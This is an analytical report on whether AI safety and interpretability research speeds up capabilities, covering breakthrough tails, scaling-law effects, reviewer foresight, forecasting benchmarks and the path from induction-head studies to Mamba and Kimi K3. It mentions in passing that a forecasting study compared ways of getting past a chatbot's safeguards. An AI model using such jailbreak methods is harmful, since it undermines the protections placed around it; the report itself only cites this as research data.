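The reply from total progress relies on assuming that safety papers and other papers draw from the same distribution. Christiano instead applies a discount because safety researchers have different aims. But the discount for ordinary papers may not be right for breakthroughs, and even a small difference between the two would change the result a lot.

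Suppose breakthroughs account for 70% of progress and small improvements for 30%. Safety papers make up 2% of the field's papers, and each contributes a tenth as much to the small improvements as any other paper. If safety papers are also a tenth as likely as other papers to be breakthroughs, their share of total progress is 0.2%. If they are three times as likely, their share is 4.1%, about twenty times higher. Someone reviewing 50 papers could not tell which case was true, since the sample would almost certainly contain no breakthrough in either.

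Studies of other kinds of work give no reason to expect equally heavy tails. In Scherer and colleagues' data, the exponents for the most valuable cases ranged from 0.43 for American patents to 1.36 for drugs. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) found that the most-cited tenth of papers from 2010 accounted for 68.5% of citation impact in the humanities and 40.6% in the agricultural sciences. *The skewness of computer science* (Franceschet, 2009) found that citations in that field are more unequal among conference papers than among journal papers.

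There is a good argument that large capability gains are rarer in safety research. A new idea usually needs a lot of testing and tuning before it improves a leading model, and people do that work when they care about performance. The transformer's inventors were measuring translation quality from the start. A safety researcher measuring how often a model lies could come across an equally good design without realizing it, although someone else might read the paper and try it. Thousands of engineers are also looking directly for performance gains, so any left for others to discover by accident are probably small or hard to find.

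The argument for a fatter tail is that research into how neural networks work might occasionally explain how to build a much better one, even though it rarely improves anything at once. Safety researchers have more reason to do this research than engineers under pressure to improve a product, who tend to try changes they can test quickly. Someone who understood a trained network well enough to write out its computations by hand could probably see where it wastes computation. However, most past advances in AI came from broad ideas combined with trial and error, and owed little to a detailed understanding of trained networks.

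For work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, the thinner tail seems much more likely, and Christiano's discount is probably safe to use. For basic research on how networks compute, the discount still makes sense for small improvements, but there is little evidence about breakthroughs.

### If nobody can tell which papers are dangerous

If nothing distinguishes one paper from another beforehand, the average is the right estimate of each one's expected effect. People who worry about rare breakthroughs often hold the conflicting beliefs that nobody can recognise a breakthrough in advance and that the average is a poor guide to the next paper.

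*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), an article by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a lottery in which a thousand people each buy a ticket and one wins. Before the draw, every ticket is worth a thousandth of the prize, even though one will turn out to be worth a fortune and the rest nothing.

In the example with one breakthrough per 1,000 papers, a safety paper that looks like any other has an expected effect of 0.4 days, even though its actual effect will be either 0.1 day or 300 days. A researcher who estimates the effect of publishing at 0.1 day, because nearly all papers have that effect, is using the median instead of the mean. Rare breakthroughs are a sound objection to that mistake and to averages taken from small samples, but not to the true average or to an estimate of it that starts from total progress.

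The average does mislead if people can partly predict which papers are dangerous. Suppose a quick check flags 10% of papers, and these include 80% of the breakthroughs. A flagged paper then has an expected effect of 2.5 days, and an unflagged one has an expected effect of 0.17 days. The overall average of 0.4 days is more than twice the figure for unflagged papers and about a sixth of the figure for flagged ones. More than 99% of flagged papers are still harmless, so a researcher whose flagged papers have all turned out well has learned very little about the next one.

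In other fields, people can foresee some of the inequality, but much less than they see afterwards. 80,000 Hours collected studies of the cost-effectiveness of health, education and climate programmes. In the larger data sets, the top 2.5% of programmes looked roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the article, guesses that programmes chosen in advance would really be about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, partly because measurement errors have often inflated the top results. For example, an international review published in 2006 estimated that $1,000 spent on malaria nets would save 90 years of healthy life. By 2022, figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6 years, which still left nets among the best options available.

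Science may be more predictable than a lottery. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd (2021) reviewed evidence and found that scientists' past citations help predict their future citations and awards. But they caution that a predictor can be useful without its predictions being heavy-tailed. For example, a test might reliably identify papers with twice the average risk but be unable to identify any with a hundred times the average. Their evidence is also about people's careers, and a single paper is probably harder to predict.

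Even a correct average may not be enough to decide whether to publish. Taleb and colleagues argue that risk managers should plan for extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest seas instead of the average sea level. They limit this advice to risks that can multiply and threaten a whole system, such as a pandemic. Whether it applies here depends on how harm grows with lost time. If losing 300 days at once is as bad as losing 0.3 days a thousand times, the average is enough. If harm grows with the square of the time lost, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 300 days is a thousand times as bad as a certain loss of 0.3 days. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. But a sudden advance would give governments and safety researchers less chance to adjust than a gradual one, so breakthroughs deserve some extra weight.

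## Whether a breakthrough can be recognised before it spreads

Researchers can hold back a breakthrough only if they recognise it before publication, and they usually have a small budget for experiments. Small experiments can lead them to underestimate a breakthrough, because some methods show most of their value only in large training runs.

### Why a breakthrough can look modest in a small test

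Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word. The rest, called the excess loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C has an excess loss of A/C^a under an old method and B/C^b under a new one. The exponents set how fast each method improves with compute, so the new method has the steeper curve if b is larger than a.

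The new method reaches the old one's excess loss with a different amount of compute, C′, for which

B/C′^b = A/C^a

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a/b is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 1.6 and a millionfold rise by about 16. A method with a threefold gain in a small test would then have a gain of about 48× in a model trained with a million times the compute, but in the small test it would look no better than a method whose gain stays at 3×.

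A method can even look harmful at first. With the same exponents, a method that needs twice as much compute as the old one in the small test would need only an eighth as much after the millionfold rise. Most researchers would have dropped it long before then. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and Sanderson and colleagues saw signs of it when they trained small language models. Methods they expected to help only with a lot of compute made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. Sanderson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales.

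In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The ratio is 0.72, so the transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.28. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 2.5. On their fitted curves, an LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute for the stricter target than for the easier one, so the gain should rise by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6, which is close to the measured rise. Extending the curves to the compute of a 2017 model gives the gain of about 77×.

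The balance between model size and the amount of training text is an even clearer case, because the benefit of getting it right barely shows in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute that developers wasted if they followed OpenAI's 2020 advice instead of DeepMind's 2022 correction. At 10¹⁹ operations, the formula gives almost no difference. At 10²⁰, the older advice requires about 20% more compute, and the difference reaches the full 3.7× only at a 2023 compute budget. Anyone who had tested the correction early, at 10¹⁹ operations, would have concluded that it didn't matter.

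### Measuring the slope

A careful researcher can partly avoid this problem by training both methods at several small sizes and comparing how fast each improves. The experiments that revealed the transformer's steeper curve used very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues ran the final versions in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. The fitted curves matched the results closely, and the margin of error on each exponent was at most 0.001. A small academic group could have afforded this test soon after the transformer appeared.

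But the margin of error covers only the fit. The best learning rate, which sets how much the network's numbers change at each training step, depends on both the design and the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every design. If a researcher tunes a design badly at the larger sizes, its curve will seem shallower than it really is. This is especially likely with a new idea, since nobody has experience tuning it.

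A capable team can go wrong even with careful methods, as OpenAI did in its 2020 advice, which it based on curves fitted to many training runs. Later studies traced the error to the small size of the models, the way the team counted parameters, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model. The error became serious only at scales well beyond those the team tested.

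Small experiments have been enough to produce many of the methods in use today. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. Nine needed a negligible amount, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to check that the results were as good.

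This is good evidence that people can find important methods with little compute, but weaker evidence that they can recognise them. Barnett started from methods that had already succeeded, so his list leaves out the ideas that looked equally good in small tests and then faded, which are the ones that would cause false alarms. He also points out that many of the original papers contain no large-scale test, and that later work may have used much more compute to confirm a method. The compute used in the original papers also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none.

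Growing budgets also make scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly built version might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the advantage would still be obvious. The companies with the most compute are therefore in the best position to recognise such innovations. A safety researcher with a few chips may publish an idea that looks ordinary, and a company may discover within weeks that it works much better at scale.

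### How the transformer looked in 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) tested the transformer on two translation tasks. It scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The paper also emphasised that the transformer took much less time to train than earlier systems.

The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS, which published the three reviews (NIPS, 2017). All three reviewers liked the paper. One called it "already the talk of the community", reported that many people were trying to reproduce the results, and expected it to affect language research almost instantly. The same reviewer thought that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly new and that the achievement was in combining them. Another put the improvement over earlier systems at about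 one BLEU point. This reviewer wanted significance tests for the comparisons between versions of the model, and evidence that it did better on long sentences.

None of the reviewers mentioned training much larger models, the source of most of the transformer's later advantage. In Google's August 2017 announcement, *Transformer*, Uszkoreit went a little beyond translation and described the design as particularly well suited to language understanding.

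BLEU scores rise slowly with compute, so even a one-point improvement can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. If someone in 2017 had done the calculation that Sanderson and colleagues did, and found a gain of at least 20×, they would have had good reason to single the paper out.

Experts therefore saw within months that the transformer was important, though not how important. But the paper was already public by then, and part of the reviewer's evidence was that other people were copying it. Only its inventors and their colleagues at Google could have recognised the breakthrough before it spread, and they chose to publish it.

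### Reviewers' scores and later citations

The transformer is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. In a larger test, the programme chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, with only 22 in common.

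Seven years later, the chairs returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and compared reviewers' scores for all 414 accepted papers with the logarithm of each paper's citations. The correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers were more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

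They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations. Some were later cited hundreds or thousands of times, and the most cited had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, as someone looking for breakthroughs would need to do.

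The reviewers knew more than the near-zero correlation suggests. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and a correlation is weaker when one of the quantities covers a narrow range. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives a more favourable reading of the same experiment. The two committees disagreed on about 26% of papers, compared with the 37.5% expected from random decisions, and the part of the score that reviewers agreed on predicted impact to some extent. The reviewers' main task was to judge quality, but when the conference asked them directly about impact, their answers were only a little better.

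Citations are a poor measure of effects on capabilities, and an idea's value may also take longer than seven years to show up in them. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea behind mixture-of-experts to 1991. Researchers applied it to language models in 2017, and the large gains came when engineers learned to spread many experts across many chips. By 2022, one such transformer trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary transformer that did the same amount of computation per word. No experiment possible in 1991 would have shown this gain. To foresee it, a reviewer would have had to predict the chips and the size of the models as well as the value of the idea.

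Attention also predates the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues note in their abstract that the best translation systems already used it to connect the part that read a sentence to the part that wrote the translation. Their contribution was to remove nearly everything else. Someone screening the earlier attention papers for danger would have seen a useful addition to LSTMs.

### Predicting the results of experiments

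Several recent studies test foresight more directly by asking people or language models to predict an experiment's result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The task was to predict, from descriptions alone, which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks.

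Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 of these pairs. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%), which is no better than chance. Picking the most accurate specialist for each topic after the fact raised the figure to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 older pairs, and that could search earlier papers, got 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, luck can easily move a score by seven points in either direction, so the gap between the trained model and the specialists is uncertain. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is more reliable, the trained model got 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the special training got about 52%.

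The specialists spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement and saw no data, while researchers deciding whether to publish can see their own results. But choosing the better of two ideas is much easier than picking the one idea in a thousand that will change the field.

More recent models can estimate the size of an effect as well as its direction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on working programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, including one about predicting New York taxi fares. Three models proposed changes to the programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, and then carried them out, which gave 269 usable results. Five models then predicted each new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change.

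Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the real outcomes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worst, predicting the right direction for 69% of the changes, with an R² of 0.13. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on a task about identifying abusive comments and 0.39 on one about identifying dog breeds.

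All five models underestimated the large improvements. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations (a measure of the spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Forecasters who are unsure which ideas will work should make moderate predictions, though Bansal and colleagues treat the underestimation as a systematic bias. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have predicted only about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme. Even good forecasts will underestimate the biggest successes, and this matters most for breakthroughs.

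Forecasts improve when models have records of similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments on training and running language models, totalling over 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. When models could draw on earlier experiments from the same project, the rank correlation between their predictions and the real results rose by 0.27. When a model had to choose which experiment to run on Alibaba's Qwen3, records from three other projects reduced its loss from bad choices by 78% compared with having no records. AI companies have far more such records than anyone else, including many from unpublished failed experiments.

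AI systems may also make testing an idea easier than arguing about it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. Models and experts could only describe experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's result with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. But *TasteVal* used only problems with quick feedback that fit within 40 hours on one chip, so its results don't show whether models can recognise an idea that helps only at a much larger scale.

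### What companies hold back

AI companies behave as if they can tell which results are valuable. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), described a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

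That researcher had the benefit of hindsight, since the same company published the transformer in 2017. The embargo also doesn't require anyone to recognise a breakthrough, because a company can delay every paper on a commercially important subject and lose little if most turn out to be ordinary. Some of the delays had nothing to do with breakthroughs. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

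There is no public record of which papers DeepMind delayed, which it released at once, and how much each mattered later, so outsiders can't judge how well it recognises breakthroughs early. The policy shows that experienced people think sorting papers roughly by subject is worthwhile, even if they can't identify the one paper that matters.

### Accidental insights and deliberate tests

Safety researchers disagree about whether they could make a breakthrough without realising it. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, thinks understanding a neural network helps people control it and improve it in roughly equal measure. Some insights may help with one more than the other, but he doubts anyone could say in advance which ones. He expects that researchers would often know only years after publication, when the field had worked out everything that could be done with the idea.

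Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, thinks people overestimate how easily they could advance capabilities by accident. The field produces far more ideas than anyone can test, most of them fail, and engineers have learned to ignore the ones without strong evidence. The valuable part is knowing which ideas work, and that requires experiments that measure performance. Chan thinks anyone who goes out of their way to run such experiments should notice that they are now doing capabilities research. He agrees that the researcher should reconsider publishing if the experiments succeed.

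Chan also points out that explanations have been a poor guide to what works. Several successful methods, such as layer normalisation and the Adam training algorithm, arguably worked for different reasons from the ones their inventors gave, and many elegant theories led to nothing useful. Newcomers who learn only about the successes, with explanations added afterwards, overestimate the value of an insight.

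The transformer supports Chan's view, since its inventors measured performance throughout and knew when they published that it beat the alternatives. Mixture-of-experts fits Bushnaq's view better, since the idea was public for decades before its main benefit appeared. The two views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of paper. Chan is mostly right about finished methods, because a method without test results is unlikely to attract attention. Bushnaq worries about explanations that help other people invent methods later. Someone who writes such an explanation may never test performance, in which case Chan's warning sign would not appear.

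Chan's argument also gives less protection as ideas become easier to test. When each idea takes an engineer several weeks to test, companies will ignore nearly all the untested ideas in safety papers. If AI agents can read every new paper and test its suggestions cheaply, an idea will no longer stay obscure because its author didn't test it. The *TasteVal* results suggest this is becoming realistic for ideas that show a benefit in small experiments.

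### How much an imperfect screen would achieve

A check can prevent most of the harm even if most of the papers it flags are not breakthroughs. Suppose that one safety paper in 1,000 is a breakthrough for capabilities, and reviewers have a check that flags 80% of breakthroughs and 5% of other papers. Out of 100,000 papers, 100 would be breakthroughs. The check would flag 80 of them, along with 4,995 of the other 99,900 papers.

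| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other papers | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 1.6% of the flagged papers are breakthroughs, yet by holding back about 5% of papers the reviewers stop 80% of the breakthroughs.

The check reduces the total effect by less, because ordinary papers also speed up AI a little. With the same invented effects as before, 300 days for a breakthrough and 0.1 days for any other paper, it removes about 61% of the total. Holding back 5% of papers could also remove more than 5% of the benefit to safety. If the check tends to flag unusually deep or original work, it will hold back many of the papers that would have helped safety most.

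These figures assume a very good check. Suppose instead that reviewers rank papers by predicted impact and flag the top 5%, and that predicted and actual impact both follow bell curves when impact is on a logarithmic scale. If the correlation between them is 0.16, as it was for the impact question at the 2014 conference, reviewers will flag about 13% of the breakthroughs. If it is 0.25, they will flag about 20%. To flag 80%, they would need a correlation of about 0.7.

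Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of 0.7 in the study by Bansal and colleagues (the square root of its R² of 0.49), but it was predicting the immediate results of small changes to competition programs. Nobody has shown that a person or a model can predict the long-term impact of research papers that well. A screen no better than the 2014 reviewers would miss at least four out of five breakthroughs.

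## Interpretability research and the search for alternatives to attention

Bushnaq worries about explanations that other people later use to build better models. The best-documented case started at Anthropic in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of how transformers pick up patterns from the text they are given. Later that year, Stanford researchers cited it as a starting point for an alternative to the transformer. By 2026, one of the largest models with public weights used a less compute-intensive mechanism instead of ordinary attention in three quarters of its layers. The citations only partly establish whether the Anthropic study contributed to that model.

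### Induction heads

An attention layer contains many heads, each computing its own weights over the earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story introduces "Captain Okoro" and the word "Captain" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Okoro" also carries the information "preceded by Captain". When the model reaches the second "Captain", the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies "Okoro" into the prediction. The method also works for invented names, because it relies on repetition rather than on what the words mean.

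Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to follow a pattern in the prompt without further training. If they were right, any design meant to replace attention would need another mechanism for in-context learning.

### Why induction is hard with a fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, which makes copying easy but long texts expensive. Designers who want cheaper models usually go back to a memory of fixed size, as in the LSTM. State-space models do this in a way that avoids the LSTM's slow training. At each token t, the model updates its memory x from the input u and produces an output y:

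x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t

A, B, C and D are learned numbers that stay the same at every token. The output is therefore a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, and chips can compute these sums for the whole passage at once. But the weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back it is. A single layer of this kind can learn to look three tokens back, but it can't learn to find where "Captain" last appeared.

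Memory size is another limit. Suppose a text pairs 1,000 names with 1,000 codes, and each code is one of 4,096 possibilities. To answer a question about any name, a model has to store 12 bits per code, or 12,000 bits in total, and twice as many for a list twice as long. A transformer's record grows with the text, but a model with a fixed memory eventually runs out of room and has to discard some pairs before reading the question that determines which one it needs.

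### H3, Hyena and Mamba

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested state-space models on two toy tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then has to give the value that belongs to one of the keys. These are the scores for two-layer models:

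| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens with one another. H3 adds both abilities. One of its memories holds the last few tokens and shifts them along one place at each step. Another holds information for the rest of the text. Multiplications between the two act as gates.

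Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When H3 reaches "3", the shifting memory holds the previous token, "a", so the gate lets "3" into the long-term memory. When "a" appears again, another gate releases the "3". An induction head works similarly, linking each token to the one before it and later matching the current token against those links.

The repair also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. An H3 hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6. But the older Gated State Spaces design scored 19.8 with two attention layers added, so among the hybrids the new design lowered perplexity by only 0.2.

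In explaining their choice of tasks, Fu and colleagues write that others had "proposed [them] as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers", and cite Olsson's paper. For associative recall itself, they cite a 2016 paper on recurrent networks that is unrelated to safety.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 to a longer chain of gates and convolutions (weighted sums over neighbouring or distant tokens). They described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer while using 20% less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25×. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 11% of the transformer's own gain if that gain was 7.2×, and 4% if it was 352×. Hyena's bigger advantage was speed on long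 texts. At 64,000 tokens, its central operation ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version of attention.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023. Dao had co-led the work on H3. In Mamba, A and B change with every token. The network computes a number from the current token that sets how much of the old memory to erase and how much of the new token to store. When the number is large, the token largely replaces the old memory, and when it is close to zero, the memory stays almost unchanged. The update is still linear in the memory, so chips can process a passage in parallel by combining neighbouring updates in pairs, then combining the pairs.

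Mamba matched modern transformers on training efficiency and took much less compute to run. But its memory still has a fixed size, so it can't copy an arbitrarily long passage.

### How Chan's view changed

H3 worried some safety researchers and helped start the 2023 debate about publishing interpretability findings. Chan thought H3 was little evidence either way. Researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none of those improvements had kept working in larger models or been used in frontier models. He thought any future advance of this kind was extremely unlikely to improve frontier models.

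After reading the Mamba paper, he wrote that this argument felt "substantially weaker". He now considered the line of work from H3 to Mamba the strongest case that mechanistic interpretability has real capability externalities, though he didn't know whether Mamba would matter much.

He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit. By his account, the Mamba paper names interpretability as one inspiration because it prompted the designers to ask what a simple linear memory couldn't do. But studying models on toy tasks was a much older idea, and Gu and Dao didn't use Olsson's own measurements.

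He is right that the tasks are old. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, traces work on associative recall to 1969, when researchers took the idea from psychological models of human memory. By 2014, others were testing neural networks with a version very close to the modern one. Interpretability research added a reason to think that the test was important for language models. A state-space researcher could have run it in 2021, but would have had less evidence that a low score explained the performance gap with transformers.

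By the end of 2023, some researchers were deliberately using interpretability this way. *Zoology* calls this "mechanistic design", which means using an account of how a network works to design new networks and training methods. This makes it harder to call the externality accidental, at least on the part of the people who read the interpretability papers.

### What the repairs turned out to do

H3's near-perfect recall score came from a test with a vocabulary of just 10 symbols. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used 8,192 keys and values and put 32 pairs in each text. They trained small networks of each design in several sizes and recorded the probability that each network gave to the right answer. These are the best results:

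| Design | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 100% |
| Based (short convolutions and linear attention) | 98.9% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.8% |

H3 and Hyena failed to show the ability they were designed to have. The networks were tiny and were trained on about 100,000 examples, so more training might have helped, but the other designs had the same limits.

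Arora and colleagues then looked inside the networks. They replaced the key in the text with a different one, which stopped the network from giving the right answer, and then restored the original internal numbers at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Mamba linked keys to their values mostly in its short convolution, a component that had received little attention. Before each memory update, the convolution computes a weighted sum of the current token and the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or narrowed it to the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. With a convolution covering two tokens, Mamba could learn it again.

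This result ties Mamba more closely to interpretability research, but it also makes the connection less certain. H3's designers added a shifting memory because an earlier model was poor at recall, and Poli and colleagues describe that memory as a way to obtain a short convolution. Arora and colleagues point out that Olsson's paper had already shown a one-layer attention model learning induction with the help of a convolution two tokens wide. So the component that Mamba depends on appears both in H3 and in the interpretability study that the H3 paper cites. But convolutions are among the oldest tools in neural networks, and Hyena failed even though it also has a short convolution.

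Mamba's dependence on the convolution is also specific to the task. Arora and colleagues built a second test in which a simple grammar generates the text, so a key and its value need not be next to each other. Mamba reached 93.4% on it without a convolution, by learning a two-layer method like the transformer's.

### From linear attention to Kimi K3

In October 2025, Moonshot AI described a hybrid design in which most layers have a fixed-size memory and the rest use full attention. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that it is the first such hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. They trained both designs on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.2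 for full attention. It averaged 54.5 on long texts, compared with 52.2, though it lost on two of the tests. With a million tokens of context, it needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens and generated text up to six times as fast.

The memory in Kimi Delta Attention is a matrix W that stores pairs of keys and values. Multiplying W by a key gives back roughly the value stored with it. When a new key k and value v arrive, the model updates the matrix, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out, in a way that amounts to

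W_new = W D + β (v − W D k) kᵀ

D shrinks the old contents, so older information gradually fades. W D k is the value that the memory currently returns for this key. The term in brackets is the error in that value, and β sets how much of the error to correct. The simplest form of linear attention makes no such correction and adds every new pair on top of the old ones, so the pairs increasingly interfere with each other.

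Kimi Linear builds directly on Gated DeltaNet, in which D is a single number for each attention head. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate number for each feature of the key, so it can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. Nvidia's *Gated DeltaNet-2* also controls erasing and writing separately, whereas the earlier designs use β for both.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 and reduces computation in the other 24 by letting each token attend to at most 2,048 selected positions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention.

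In Kimi's launch announcement, Moonshot placed K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models it tested. An alternative to attention has therefore come close to the frontier, which seemed unlikely given Chan's original argument. But his argument was about advances that come from interpretability, and this advance has several possible sources.

### Tracing the design

*Kimi Linear* mainly cites research on linear attention. A 2020 paper introduced the idea of replacing the transformer's growing record with a matrix of associations, and a 2021 paper added the correction step by applying an older learning rule to that matrix. Both papers predate Olsson's study. Songlin Yang co-wrote both Gated DeltaNet and *Kimi Linear*, which links the two directly.

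The link to state-space models is Gated DeltaNet, whose full title describes it as an improvement to Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. Raschka explains that it combines Mamba-2's forgetting with the correction step. *Kimi Linear* cites Mamba, Mamba-2 and *Zoology*, but not H3, Hyena or Olsson's paper.

| Part of Kimi Linear | Source that its paper cites | Link to interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix of associations | Linear attention (2020) | None in the citations |
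| Correction before writing | DeltaNet (2021) | None in the citations |
| Forgetting | Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 | Indirect, through Mamba |
| Short convolutions | Gated DeltaNet; also Mamba-2 and *Zoology* | Indirect, if they came through Mamba |
| Recall test | *Zoology* | Indirect, through a paper that cites Olsson |

The two lines of research had also overlapped before Moonshot combined them. Fu and colleagues write that linear attention loosely inspired H3 and that they took H3's multiplications from it. The 2016 paper they cite for associative recall is about "fast weights", connections that change while a network processes its input. The researchers who added the correction step to linear attention in 2021 described its memory as fast weights too. Research on fast weights could therefore have supplied both the recall test and much of the repair without help from safety research.

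Short convolutions are worth tracing because they made recall work in Mamba. *Kimi Linear* applies them just before the memory update, citing Gated DeltaNet, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* shows that K3 has kept them at a width of four tokens. In Moonshot's tests on a smaller model, removing them raised perplexity on held-out text from 5.65 to 5.70, while a version with only full attention scored 5.77. By that measure, the convolutions account for about two fifths of the new design's advantage over full attention, compared with about a quarter on the training text. This evidence doesn't show that the convolutions reached Moonshot from H3. Designers can adopt the same low-compute component for different reasons, and the citation to Gated DeltaNet covers only the last step of that possible path.

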